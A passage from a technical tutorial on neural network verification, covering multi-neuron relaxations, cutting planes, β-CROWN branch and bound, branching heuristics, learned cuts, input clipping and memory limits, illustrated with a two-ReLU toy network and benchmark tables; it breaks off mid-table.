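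The matrix includes products of different neurons' values, so it can capture interactions within a layer. Salman and colleagues note that this relaxation is sometimes tighter than the triangles and sometimes looser, for example when a layer has only one neuron. They also saw no clear way to extend it beyond ReLU. On the two-ReLU network, the basic version again gives −0.5, because the pair h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.5 at x = −1 satisfies its conditions. Further conditions on the product of h₁ and h₂ can exclude that pair.

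A cutting plane is a linear inequality that every real state of the network satisfies and some points of the relaxation violate, such as 2h₁ − 3h₂ ≥ 0 on the two-ReLU network. A linear program can take it as one more condition. In bound propagation, the tool instead multiplies the left side by a number γ ≥ 0 and subtracts it from the output before the backward pass. The subtracted quantity is never negative on the real network, so the result is a valid lower bound for any γ:

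y ≥ h₁ − h₂ − γ(2h₁ − 3h₂) = (1 − 2γ)h₁ + (3γ − 1)h₂.

At γ = 0 the problem is the same as before, and the best bound is −0.5. At γ = ⅓ the second neuron drops out of the bound, leaving y ≥ ⅓h₁. The lower line h₁ ≥ 0 then gives the exact bound of 0. A tool can improve γ and the slopes together by gradient steps.

Finding useful inequalities in a large network is the harder part. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, point to earlier work that extracts them from an integer programming solver, an approach that may not scale to larger networks. Other tools learn cuts during the search, but those cuts are not available at the root, before any splitting.

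### A partial version in Marabou

Shmuel and Katz tried a compromise in Marabou, a verifier that alternates between computing bounds and splitting on neurons. Their method adds joint constraints for a few selected neurons and keeps ordinary single-neuron bounds for the others. One round has five steps:

1. DeepPoly computes single-neuron bounds for the whole network.
2. A scoring rule, adapted from a rule for choosing which neuron to split, rates every unstable neuron. The method takes the layer with the highest total score and selects its two or three highest-rated neurons.
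3. It sets up inequalities over these neurons with coefficients of −1, 0 and 1. There are 4 possible combinations for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four, which is why the method stops at three.
4. It tightens the constant in each inequality by bounding every combination of active and inactive neurons separately. It then keeps the loosest of these constants, so that the inequality holds in every case.
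5. Linear programs use the new inequalities to narrow the limits on the network's neurons.

The method repeats these steps for up to ten rounds, or until the limits stop changing. Marabou then starts its usual search, with DeepPoly computing the bounds after each split. The results therefore measure how much a better starting relaxation helps the whole run, and some of the solved queries still needed splitting.

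The test had 344 robustness queries about six fully connected MNIST networks with 280 to 800 hidden neurons. Each query had a limit of 14,100 seconds on a dual-core machine with 4 GB of memory. Shmuel and Katz compared the partial method with unmodified Marabou and with a version that builds joint constraints for nearly all unstable neurons. A query counts as solved if the tool either proved the property or refuted it. (A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero.)

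| Network | Queries | Unmodified Marabou | Selected neurons | Nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 layers of 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 layers of 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 layers of 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, products and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
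| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

The partial method solved 99 more queries than unmodified Marabou, but 65 of those came from one network. The version with nearly all neurons usually ran out of time. On the network with products and softmax, however, the time limit was long enough to compute the additional constraints, and that version solved every query, averaging 6,485 seconds each, while the partial method solved 29.

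The method solved 301 queries when it chose neurons with its scoring rule and 273 when it chose them at random. A method that tightens the limits with similar linear programs, but without joint constraints, solved only 194.

Shmuel and Katz also compared one round of tightening with ten, and most of the benefit came from the first round. With one round, the method solved 298 queries in an average of 451 seconds per solved query. With ten, it solved 301 in an average of 619 seconds. The averages leave out unsolved queries, so the three additional queries may have raised the ten-round average if they were slow. But the average time also rose on the network with sign and max functions, from 5,607 to 6,138 seconds, even though both settings solved 18 queries there.

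These results are for small networks on a single dataset, and 144 of the 344 queries concern the same image. The study did not compare the method with k-ReLU, with the later multi-neuron method PRIMA, or with GPU-based bound propagation tools.

### What a relaxation can express

Networks that compute the same function can differ in how easy they are to bound. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) asked in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* which continuous piecewise linear functions have at least one ReLU network that a given relaxation bounds exactly, meaning that the bounds equal the true range on every box of inputs, however small.

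For functions of one input, the answers are mostly positive:

- Interval bounds are exact for some network of every monotone function, meaning one that never decreases or never increases. They can't be exact for functions that turn around, such as |x|.
- Triangles can be exact for every monotone function and every convex one. Baader and colleagues left the general case open.
- A joint relaxation of a whole layer can be exact for every piecewise linear function, with a network that has only one hidden layer.

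The function of the two-ReLU network is monotone, and ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)), which intervals bound exactly, is one network that computes it.

Baader and colleagues prove that triangles already fail with two inputs, because no finite ReLU network for the maximum of a and b has exact triangle bounds on every box. A finite network has only finitely many kinks, so some small region around a point with a = b contains no kink except the one along the line a = b. In that region, they can replace the network with b + ReLU(a − b) without making the triangle bounds looser. The replacement has the error from the earlier example, an upper bound of 1.5 instead of 1 on the unit square, scaled down to the size of the region.

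The theorem is about exact bounds. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier result that every continuous function on a bounded, closed set of inputs has, for any chosen error ε, a ReLU network whose interval bounds are within ε of the true range. So if a property holds with a positive margin, the theorem does not rule out proving it with a relaxation on some network that computes nearly the same function, though finding that network by training is a separate problem.

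Joint relaxations have limits too, even the strongest one that handles one layer at a time, which takes the convex hull of each whole layer. Mao and colleagues prove that for any input set with flat sides and any number T, some ReLU network has a true minimum at least T above this relaxation's bound.

One example network has two inputs between −1 and 1. Its first layer outputs two numbers, u₁ and u₂, and the later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The first layer can output (2, 0) and (0, 2), so the convex hull of its outputs contains their midpoint, (1, 1). No input produces that point. The final output there would be 0, but the network's true minimum is 1. Constraints on the later layers can't remove the midpoint, because the relaxation never connects those layers directly to the input.

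Covering several layers at once does not remove the problem. Mao and colleagues prove the same result for relaxations that cover any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%. Their proof takes a network with this problem and inserts identity layers between its two halves until no group of layers that the relaxation treats together spans both halves. Their result also extends to sigmoid and tanh. A relaxation of the entire network is exact, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues point out that computing it is no easier than the original verification problem. These theorems show that networks with large gaps exist, but not how common such gaps are in trained networks.

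Mao and colleagues also prove that, for any piecewise linear function and any one input set with flat sides, some network computes the function on that set and has exact bounds under the strongest one-layer relaxation. The proof adds layers that clip the output to its true minimum and maximum, so building the network requires already knowing the bounds that the verifier is supposed to compute.

Mao and colleagues contrast this with the failure of triangles, but unlike the triangle theorem, this one fixes the input set in advance. Clipping the output to its known range then makes even interval bounds exact. For example, interval bounds give the exact range of 0 to 1 for 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(m)) on the unit square, where m = b + ReLU(a − b). If a and b only go up to 0.5, the clipping has no effect, and the triangle upper bound is 0.75 when the true maximum is 0.5.

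The network b + ReLU(a − b) computes the maximum of a and b. A relaxation over a neuron and all its inputs bounds this network exactly on every box, while the triangle relaxation can't do this for any network that computes the maximum.

Mao and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, branch and bound with the strongest one-layer relaxation never ends with more subproblems than it does with a single-neuron relaxation, and on some networks it ends with exponentially fewer. Each subproblem takes longer to bound, though, so the run is not always shorter.

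## Why does the search run out of time?

On the two-ReLU network, branch and bound needs only one split to prove "y above −0.1". On larger networks the number of subproblems can grow exponentially, and the time limit may pass before the verifier has handled them all.

### Branch and bound

The verifier keeps a list of open subproblems, meaning those it has not yet proved. In outline, it works like this:

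```
bound the whole problem
if the bound proves the property: return UNSAT
open = [whole problem]
while open is not empty:
    if the time limit has passed: return inconclusive
    take a subproblem S out of open
    pick an unstable neuron or an input range, and split S there
    for each half H:
        compute a lower bound on the margin over H
        run the network at the point where that bound is lowest
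        if the point violates the property: return SAT
        if the bound is not positive: put H into open
return UNSAT
```

The two halves of a split subproblem together cover it, so the subproblem contains a counterexample exactly when at least one half does. A single unresolved subproblem out of a million therefore prevents a proof.

For a true property, the order in which the tool takes subproblems from the list does not change the total work, provided that it splits each one the same way and shares no information between them. Order matters for a false property, because the run ends as soon as the tool finds a counterexample.

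### One split on the two-ReLU network

Splitting a ReLU neuron creates two subproblems, one where its input is at least zero and one where it is negative, so the neuron is stable in both.

The second ReLU in y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) has x as its input, so the split is at x = 0.

- If x ≥ 0, both neurons are active and y = (x + 1) − x = 1.
- If x < 0, the second neuron outputs 0 and y = ReLU(x + 1). The lower line with slope 0 gives y ≥ 0.

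The bounds are 1 and 0. Both are above −0.1, so the property is true and the run ends with UNSAT.

Splitting the first ReLU, at x = −1, also works if the tool recomputes the second neuron's limits. Below −1, both neurons output 0, so y = 0. Above −1, the second neuron's input runs from −1 to 2, so its upper line becomes ⅔(x + 1). Then y ≥ (x + 1) − ⅔(x + 1) = ⅓(x + 1), which is at least 0.

### How β-CROWN handles a split

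Recomputing every neuron's bounds after each split takes too long, so most tools compute them once, at the root, and afterwards change only the bounds of the neurons they split. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) gives an example of a network with three hidden layers and 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, where recomputing the bounds can take 10 seconds per subproblem.

On the two-ReLU network, this keeps the split at x = −1 from improving the bound. In the half with x ≥ −1, the first neuron is exactly x + 1, but the second keeps its old limits of −2 and 2 and its old upper line (x + 2)/2, so the bound is y ≥ x/2. Plain CROWN minimizes x/2 over the whole input box and gets −1 at x = −2, which is outside this half. That is worse than the −0.5 from α-CROWN before the split.

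β-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, introduced, puts the split into the bound in the same way as a cutting plane. In this half x + 1 is never negative, so the tool can subtract β(x + 1) for any β ≥ 0:

y ≥ x/2 − β(x + 1) = (½ − β)x − β.

With β = 0 the minimum is −1 again. With β = ½ the x cancels and the bound is −0.5, the best any β gives. In a deeper network, the backward pass adds one such term for each split neuron when it reaches that neuron's layer. The tool optimises the β values together with the slopes. Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed limits, the best values give the same bound as a linear program over the triangles with the split conditions added.

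In the example, β-CROWN only gets back to −0.5, so the split has not improved the result. The remaining error comes from the second neuron's old limits.

The β terms also let the tool detect subproblems that contain no inputs. Suppose the tool has split both neurons and reaches the case where the first is inactive and the second is active. This requires both x < −1 and x ≥ 0, which is impossible. Plain CROWN can't detect the contradiction, and the earlier method of Xu and colleagues needed a linear programming solver to check for it. In β-CROWN, y is −x in this case, and the two split conditions add β₁(x + 1) and −β₂x. Choosing β₁ = 1 + β₂ makes the bound 1 + β₂ for every x, so the tool can raise the bound without limit by increasing β₂, and the subproblem counts as proved.

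Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on 100 properties of a small CIFAR-10 network called Base, with a limit of one hour per property. A branch-and-bound tool that used a linear programming solver averaged 1,021 branches in 2,368 seconds and timed out on 36% of the properties. β-CROWN averaged 208,018 branches in 118 seconds and timed out on 3%. It processed each branch about 4,000 times as fast, but this speedup combines the effects of the algorithm, the graphics processor and a better rule for choosing splits.

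Speed can also make up for a looser relaxation. In tests by Wang and colleagues on a small convolutional network for MNIST, β-CROWN proved robustness for 72.7% of images, at 7 seconds per image. The multi-neuron method PRIMA, which tightens the relaxation instead of splitting, proved 59.8% at 42 seconds. An attack had ruled out robustness for all but 73.2% of images, so β-CROWN left only 0.5% undecided. The gap was wider on one of the larger CIFAR-10 networks in the same study, where β-CROWN proved 46.5% and the attack's upper limit was 65%.

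### Splitting inputs or neurons

A tool can also halve the range of one input. On the two-ReLU network, halving the input range at 0 is the same as splitting the second ReLU, because that neuron's input is x itself. In larger networks the two choices differ.

Halving an input's range narrows the limits of every neuron that depends on it, and this also works for tanh and other curved functions. But halving the range of every input once splits the input box into 2ᵈ boxes, where d is the number of inputs. That makes 32 boxes for the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, and 2³⁰⁷² for a 32×32 colour image. Halving only a few of the pixel ranges usually changes little, because each pixel has a small effect on the output.

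A hidden neuron's input is a weighted sum of many pixels, so splitting one neuron divides the whole input box along a direction that affects the network's output. The split also removes all of that neuron's relaxation error. Verifiers therefore usually split neurons in image classifiers and inputs in small control networks.

Neuron splitting is also finite for ReLU networks. With n unstable neurons, there are at most 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive states. The network is linear in each combination, so β-CROWN can find the exact minimum there. This is the basis of its completeness proof. Wang and colleagues note that in practice, runs usually finish or time out before the tool has split every unstable neuron.

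### Many copies of the same small problem

We can see how the count grows by adding up the outputs of P copies of the two-ReLU network from the running example, each with its own input between −2 and 2. The total is never below 0, so "the total stays above −0.1" is true for every P. The counts below are hand calculations for this toy network and assume that the tool recomputes all the limits after each split.

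Each copy that the tool has not split contributes −0.5 to the bound, so the root bound is −0.5P. Splitting a copy's second ReLU raises its contribution to 0 in one half and to 1 in the other. Let N(P) be the number of subproblems the tool proves without splitting them further.

- In the half with contribution 0, the bound is −0.5(P − 1), as if the problem had P − 1 copies.
- In the half with contribution 1, the bound is −0.5(P − 1) + 1 = −0.5(P − 3), as if it had P − 3 copies.

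So N(P) = N(P − 1) + N(P − 3), and N(P) = 1 when P ≤ 0 because the bound is already high enough.

Splitting the first ReLUs is worse. Both halves then contribute 0, so a subproblem stays open until the tool has split every copy, which produces 2ᴾ subproblems.

| Copies | Root bound | Final subproblems, splitting second ReLUs | Final subproblems, splitting first ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 2 | 2 |
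| 10 | −5 | 60 | 1,024 |
| 20 | −10 | 2,745 | 1,048,576 |
| 50 | −25 | about 262 million | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

Even with the better choice, each extra copy multiplies the work by about 1.47. The search also bounds the intermediate subproblems, which doubles the total. Figures from Zhou and colleagues imply that α,β-CROWN handled about 1.2 million subproblems per second on the lsnc benchmark, which has small neural network controllers. At that speed, 50 copies would take about 58 years with the first ReLUs and about 7 minutes with the second ones, the better choice. Even with the second ReLUs, 60 copies would take more than five hours.

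If the tool keeps the limits from the root, the counts for the second ReLUs do not change, because the bounds of 0 and 1 need only a slope of 0 or 1 for the first neuron. Each half of a split on a first ReLU therefore still contributes −0.5, so splitting P of the first ReLUs produces 2ᴾ subproblems that all have the same bound as the root.

### What NP-completeness says about a slow run

In 2017, Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, an early complete verifier, and claimed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be translated into it. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers think none exists.

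Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found flaws in the earlier proofs of NP-completeness, though they saw no reason to doubt the result. They gave a new argument that the problem is in NP. The obvious evidence for a "yes" (SAT) answer is a counterexample, but a proof based on one would have to show that some counterexample has numbers short enough to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are active as the evidence. Given that list, the remaining constraints are linear, and linear programming can check them in polynomial time.

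Verification is provably hard even for networks with one layer and simple specifications. The joint relaxation of a whole layer is exact for such networks, so computing it must also be hard in general.

The theorem concerns the worst case over all networks and specifications. It implies that, unless NP-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time, every complete verifier will take more than polynomial time on some family of instances. It doesn't identify those instances or show that a particular network on which a verifier timed out is among them.

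The P-copy network is easy to verify with the right method. The copies share no inputs, so a tool that bounded each one separately would need 2 subproblems per copy, or 100 for 50 copies. A joint relaxation of the two neurons in each copy would need no splits. The 262 million subproblems result from using one particular relaxation with one kind of branch-and-bound search. An NP-complete problem can also have many easy instances, and verifiers decide thousands of them in each competition.

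### Margins and unstable neurons

The margin has a strong effect on the number of splits. For 20 copies the root bound is −10 and the true minimum is 0. A larger margin lets the tool close subproblems earlier:

| Property for 20 copies | Margin | Final subproblems |
|---|---|---|
| total above −0.1 | 0.1 | 2,745 |
| total above −2.6 | 2.6 | 406 |
| total above −5.1 | 5.1 | 60 |
| total above −7.6 | 7.6 | 9 |
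| total above −10.1 | 10.1 | 1 |

Every row uses the same network, input set and relaxation, but the rows differ in how much of the relaxation gap the splits have to remove.

The number of unstable neurons matters because each one can add to the gap, and a split removes the error of only one. If the gap is the sum of many small errors, no single split moves the bound much. A larger perturbation usually makes the search harder because more neurons become unstable and the margin shrinks. A tighter relaxation at the root helps because the search starts closer to the threshold.

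A network with thousands of unstable neurons can still be quick to verify if few of them affect the output bound or if the margin is large. The number of unstable neurons puts an upper limit on the size of the search but doesn't predict how large it will be.

### Choosing what to split

In the P-copy example, the choice of which neuron to split changes the count from 262 million to 10¹⁵, and the tool has to make this choice again for every open subproblem. BaBSR, a widely used rule, estimates from the current relaxation how much each split would improve the bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the best few candidates from BaBSR, computes the bounds each would give, and keeps the best one. FSB takes longer per split but usually needs fewer splits. On the Base network, β-CROWN averaged 509,609 branches with BaBSR and 208,018 with FSB.

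Li and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on counterexample-guided branching, instead start from the point where the bound fails. Their rule, called DRG, has three steps:

1. It takes the input at which the linear lower bound is lowest. For a box, this only requires the sign of each coefficient.
2. It runs the real network at that point and ends with SAT if the counterexample is not spurious.
3. It scores each unstable neuron by the distance between its upper line and the real ReLU at that point, multiplied by the size of the neuron's coefficient in the bound. It splits the neuron with the highest score.

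The rule ignores neurons whose lower line appears in the bound. Li and colleagues argue that the tool can adjust the slope of that line, while the upper line stays fixed until a split changes it.

This reasoning leads to the correct neuron in the two-ReLU network. The relaxed network has its minimum at x = −1, where the second neuron's upper line is 0.5 too high and the first neuron has no upper-line error to count. But the shortcut in step 1 returns x = −2, where the upper line and the ReLU agree, so both scores are zero and the neurons tie. A linear programming solver would find x = −1, but Li and colleagues rejected it as too slow for thousands of subproblems in parallel.

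They compared the three rules inside α,β-CROWN:

| Network | Rule | Mean branches | Median branches | Mean time (s) | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | BaBSR | 1,699 | 1 | 9.80 | 0% |
| | DRG | 8 | 0 | 7.07 | 0% |
| | FSB | 6 | 0 | 10.27 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | BaBSR | 33,533 | 5 | 25.18 | 3% |
| | DRG | 52,884 | 4 | 30.90 | 4% |
| | FSB | 19,768 | 3 | 19.61 | 2% |
| CIFAR-10 Base | BaBSR | 63,474 | 52 | 40.66 | 5% |
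| | DRG | 48,757 | 50 | 29.37 | 4% |
| | FSB | 34,936 | 32 | 26.11 | 3% |
| MNIST ConvBig | BaBSR | 911 | 0 | 8.53 | 1% |
| | DRG | 996 | 0 | 9.64 | 1% |
| | FSB | 651 | 0 | 8.40 | 1% |

DRG clearly beat BaBSR on the Deep network but was worse on average on Wide and ConvBig. FSB needed the fewest branches on all four networks, and DRG was faster than FSB only on Deep. A difference of one percentage point in timeouts probably amounts to a single property, so I don't give such differences much weight.

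On Wide, at least half of the properties needed five branches or fewer under every rule, while the mean was in the tens of thousands. A few properties account for nearly all the branches, and these are the ones that time out.

A bad branching rule can make an easy problem slow. Li and colleagues tried a version of DRG that used the real network's gradients instead of the relaxation's coefficients. On the Deep network, this change raised the mean number of branches from 8 to 310,939.

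### Learning from closed subproblems

Plain branch and bound discards each subproblem after proving it. Some tools also record why the proof worked and use that reason elsewhere in the search.

The simplest case is a combination of neuron states that no input can produce. In the two-ReLU network, the first neuron can't be inactive while the second is active. Gokavarapu shows how to turn such a contradiction into a conflict clause, a rule that the neurons can't all be in those states at once. Here, the clause is that either the first neuron is active or the second is inactive. If the contradiction doesn't depend on the rest of the subproblem, the clause holds in every subproblem. The tool can then skip any later subproblem that violates it, and wherever the first neuron is inactive, it can fix the second as inactive without splitting. NeuralSAT builds its search around such clauses, a technique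 it takes from solvers for logical formulas.

BICCOS learns cutting planes from subproblems it has proved. If the property holds whenever certain neurons are in certain states, any counterexample must have at least one of those neurons in a different state, and a linear inequality can express this. BICCOS also tries to drop states that the proof didn't need, since an inequality over fewer neurons rules out more combinations of states.

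With three copies of the two-ReLU network, for example, the tool might prove the subproblem where the second ReLU is inactive in copy 1 and active in copy 2. Copies 1, 2 and 3 contribute 0, 1 and −0.5, for a bound of 0.5. Without the condition on copy 1, the bound is −0.5 + 1 − 0.5 = 0, which still proves the property. So any counterexample must have the second ReLU of copy 2 inactive, and the tool can use this in every subproblem, whatever it has assumed about copy 1.

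Zhou and colleagues ran BICCOS and β-CROWN on the same hardware. The counts show how many properties each tool proved, and the last column shows the most any sound tool could prove, given the known counterexamples.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | BICCOS | Clip-and-Verify with β-CROWN | Clip-and-Verify with BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
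| CIFAR-100 (2024) | 119 | 121 | 126 | 131 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet (2024) | 135 | 138 | 140 | 144 | 157 |

The learned cuts added five proofs on oval22 but only two or three on each of the other benchmarks. On CIFAR-100, even the best combination left 37 properties with neither a proof nor a counterexample. Zhou and colleagues cite NeuralSAT's result from the 2024 competition, where it proved 138 ACAS Xu properties in 1,317 seconds. α,β-CROWN proved the same number in 281 seconds, but the two tools differ in many ways, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much conflict learning helps by itself.

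### Shrinking the subproblems

Clip-and-Verify, now part of α,β-CROWN, reuses information from the bounding step. When CROWN bounds the two-ReLU network with its usual slope, it gets y ≥ x/2, and the tool normally keeps only the minimum, −1. But the bound also proves the property for every x above −0.2, because x/2 is above −0.1 there. This leaves only the inputs from −2 to −0.2. On that range the second ReLU is inactive, and a slope of 0 for the first gives y ≥ 0, which completes the proof without a split.

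The gain shrinks as more inputs contribute. With P copies, the line is half the sum of the inputs, so a counterexample needs inputs that add up to −0.2 or less. With two copies, this only lowers each input's upper limit from 2 to 1.8. With three or more, it doesn't narrow any input's range, because whatever value one input takes, the others can be low enough to bring the sum down to −0.2.

Neuron splits also constrain the input. Assuming the first ReLU is active gives x ≥ −1, so the tool can shrink the input box and update the second neuron's limits to −1 and 2. This recovers the bound of 0 that the tool lost by keeping the old limits.

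Zhou and colleagues use such conditions in two ways. Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box. For each input, it sets all the others to the values that make the condition easiest to meet, then works out how far this input can go. The tool then recomputes every neuron's limits from linear bounds it has already stored, which takes about 0.3 seconds in the example where a full pass takes 10. Complete clipping uses the box and the condition together to tighten the limits of selected neurons directly. With a single condition, the tool searches over one multiplier, much like β, and can find the exact solution by sorting. With several, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. A round took 0.0028 seconds, while the commercial solver Gurobi, stopped after ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds and had similar accuracy.

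They tested both on three competition benchmarks where input splitting works well:

| Benchmark | Method | Subproblems | Time (s) | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | No clipping | 142,293,985 | 115 | 40 |
| | Relaxed, after each split | 66,412,652 | 98 | 40 |
| | Complete | 5,334,421 | 84 | 40 |
| ACAS Xu | No clipping | 7,154,387 | 281 | 138 |
| | Relaxed, after each split | 2,557,715 | 150 | 139 |
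| | Complete | 1,533,068 | 169 | 139 |
| nn4sys | No clipping | 4,440,252 | 1,581 | 194 |
| | Relaxed, after each split | 2,300,894 | 1,166 | 194 |
| | Complete | 2,141,288 | 2,846 | 194 |

Complete clipping cut the number of subproblems on lsnc by 96% but the time by only 27%, because each subproblem took about 20 times as long. On nn4sys, it halved the number of subproblems but nearly doubled the time. Across all three benchmarks, the method produced one additional proof.

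The savings matter more on problems far beyond the usual limits. Zhou and colleagues tried to prove that neural network controllers keep a simulated system stable over a large set of starting states, with a limit of three days per task. For a cart balancing a pole, the proof took 1,602 seconds without clipping and 142 with complete clipping, according to their slides. For a two-dimensional model of a quadrotor, α,β-CROWN timed out without clipping. It finished in about 58 hours with relaxed clipping, after 2.6 billion subproblems, and in about 22 hours with complete clipping, after 1.1 billion. When the set of starting states was larger, only complete clipping finished, in about 29 hours.

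## Why does the search run out of memory?

A verifier can also stop because the machine runs out of memory, and on a large network this can happen before the first split. The largest graphics card Kaulen and colleagues list for the 2025 competition has 24 GB of memory, in a machine with 128 GB of main memory. Ladner and colleagues list the same hardware for 2026.

The search can run out of memory storing the coefficients of bound propagation, the slopes of α-CROWN, the list of open subproblems, and any linear or integer programs that the tool passes to an outside solver.

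### A coefficient for every pair of neurons

When CROWN works backwards from a neuron, its formula has one coefficient for each neuron in the layer it has reached. The tool needs limits for a whole layer at a time, so it runs this calculation for many neurons together. If the layer being bounded has m neurons and the earlier layer has n, the coefficients form one m × n matrix for the lower limits and another for the upper limits.

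VGG16 is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and Ladner and colleagues include it in the 2026 benchmarks. Its weights take about 0.55 GB in 32-bit numbers. It has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs, and its second convolutional layer has 64 × 224 × 224 = 3,211,264 neurons. A dense matrix that links this layer to the input takes

3,211,264 × 150,528 × 4 bytes ≈ 1.9 terabytes,

or about 80 times the memory of the 24 GB card. On its way to the input, the backward pass also goes through the first convolutional layer, which has 3,211,264 neurons too, and the dense matrix there takes 41 terabytes.

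This failure happens at the root, when only one problem is in memory, so using a smaller batch of subproblems doesn't prevent it. Moving the matrix to main memory doesn't help either, because 128 GB would hold only 7% of it. Storing the matrix in 64-bit numbers would double the memory needed, and 16-bit numbers would halve it. But 16-bit numbers keep only about three significant digits, so the rounding errors could exceed a small margin.

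Much smaller networks can have the same problem. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) reports that CROWN used more than 12 GB of memory to verify one CIFAR-10 image on a small four-layer convolutional network.

The output bound needs much less memory. Comparing the correct class with one other class takes a single row of coefficients, which is 13 MB at VGG16's first convolutional layer. The inner limits use nearly all the memory in this calculation.

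### Leaving out coefficients

Most entries in the dense matrix are zero. Each convolutional neuron in VGG16 reads a window of 3 × 3 positions in the previous layer, so a neuron in the second layer depends on 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 neurons in the first layer and on 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 inputs. Storing only these windows reduces the 41 TB to 7.4 GB and the 1.9 TB to about 1 GB.

α,β-CROWN calls this storage method "patches" and uses it by default. MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, a documentation page for its interface to the tool, warns that it may not support all architectures. The alternative, "matrix", supports more networks but is slower. Switching to it can therefore fix an unsupported layer and cause a memory failure.

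The windows grow with depth. By the last convolutional layer of VGG16, each neuron depends on a window of 196 × 196 positions, which covers 77% of the inputs. That layer has 100,352 neurons, and its coefficients for the input take 46 GB with windows and 60 GB without.

A tool can also skip the backward pass for stable neurons, as Luna does. The memory this saves depends on the specification. The VGG16 properties let anywhere from one input value to all 150,528 change. One changed value can affect at most 5 × 5 × 64 = 1,600 neurons in the second layer, and their coefficients for the first layer take under 4 MB. If all the inputs change and 5% of the second layer is unstable, the dense matrix for the input still takes 97 GB, so the tool must also use the windows.

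The tool can also bound the neurons in groups, which gives the same limits but takes longer. MathWorks lists a default CROWN batch size of one billion, which in practice puts all the neurons in one group. With groups of 1,000, a dense matrix for VGG16's first layer would take 12.8 GB, but the second layer alone would need 3,212 backward passes.

Forward propagation, which auto_LiRPA also offers, stores a coefficient for each neuron-input pair. This takes little memory when few inputs vary, as in the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs. Forward propagation usually gives looser bounds than CROWN because it chooses each neuron's bounding lines without information about how later layers use that neuron.

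### The price of interval limits

Interval bounds need only two numbers per neuron, or 26 MB for VGG16's second layer. A tool can therefore save memory by switching to CROWN-IBP, which uses interval bounds for all the inner layers. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) used this method for training.

Saving memory can make the limits much looser. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) measured this loss in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, where they split the weights and coefficient matrices in α,β-CROWN's bounding library between two graphics cards. On a network with one very wide hidden layer, this reduced peak memory from 26.8 GB on one card to 13.5 GB on each of two. In deeper networks, exact inner limits would have required the cards to communicate at every step, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin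 used intervals for some of these limits.

They compared the resulting bounds with ordinary CROWN's on handwritten-digit networks with 256 neurons per layer. On the two-layer network, no inner limits needed replacing, and the bounds agreed up to rounding. The lower bounds differed by up to 5.6 on the four-layer network and by up to 792 on the six-layer network. CROWN's bound is never above the true minimum, so for the output where the difference was 792, the looser bound could prove a property only if its margin were more than 792.

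All of these bounds are sound, and the run doesn't crash. But the lack of memory leaves the final bound too low, so the tool either prints "unknown" or starts a search from a much worse root bound. A longer time limit may not help such a run, but a card with more memory might, because the tool could then compute tighter bounds.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin also tried dividing only the weights between the cards and assembling each layer's weights just before use. This gave exactly the same bounds as using one card. On wide, fully connected networks, it reduced CROWN's peak memory by only 34 to 39%, because each card still had to hold the coefficient matrices.

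### Slopes for each bounded quantity

α-CROWN chooses the slopes separately for each quantity it bounds, since a slope that is good for one can be poor for another. In the two-ReLU network, the best lower bound on y needs a slope of 0.5 for the first ReLU. The best lower bound on that ReLU's own output is 0 and needs a slope of 0, which lowers the bound on y to −2. No single slope gives both of the best bounds.

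The number of slopes grows quickly if the tool also optimises the inner limits. A network with six hidden layers of 256 neurons has 15 pairs of earlier and later hidden layers, so the lower limits need up to 15 × 256 × 256 = 983,040 slopes. If all the neurons in a bounded layer share one set of slopes, the lower limits need 15 × 256 = 3,840.

auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options* page recommends sharing for very large models, at the cost of a "slightly looser bound". By default, the library optimises only the last layer's bounds and leaves the inner limits fixed, which saves memory but gives up the chance to shrink the triangles. For products of two matrices that both depend on the input, as in attention layers, an "economic" setting computes intervals without storing every elementary multiplication. The product of two 200 × 200 matrices has 40,000 entries but involves 8 million multiplications.

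Memory use also depends on the number of output comparisons. According to MathWorks, α-CROWN processes 32 classes at a time by default, and the graphics card's memory limits this number. A CIFAR-100 classifier has 99 comparisons per image, so the tool would need four batches. Another option removes the comparisons that CROWN has already proved before α-CROWN starts. This saves memory without loosening any bound, but the option is off by default.

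Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured the peak memory on one card for two networks, the first of them at two batch sizes:

| Network | Weights | Subproblems per batch | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 256 neurons per layer | 1.5 MB | 512 | 212 MB |
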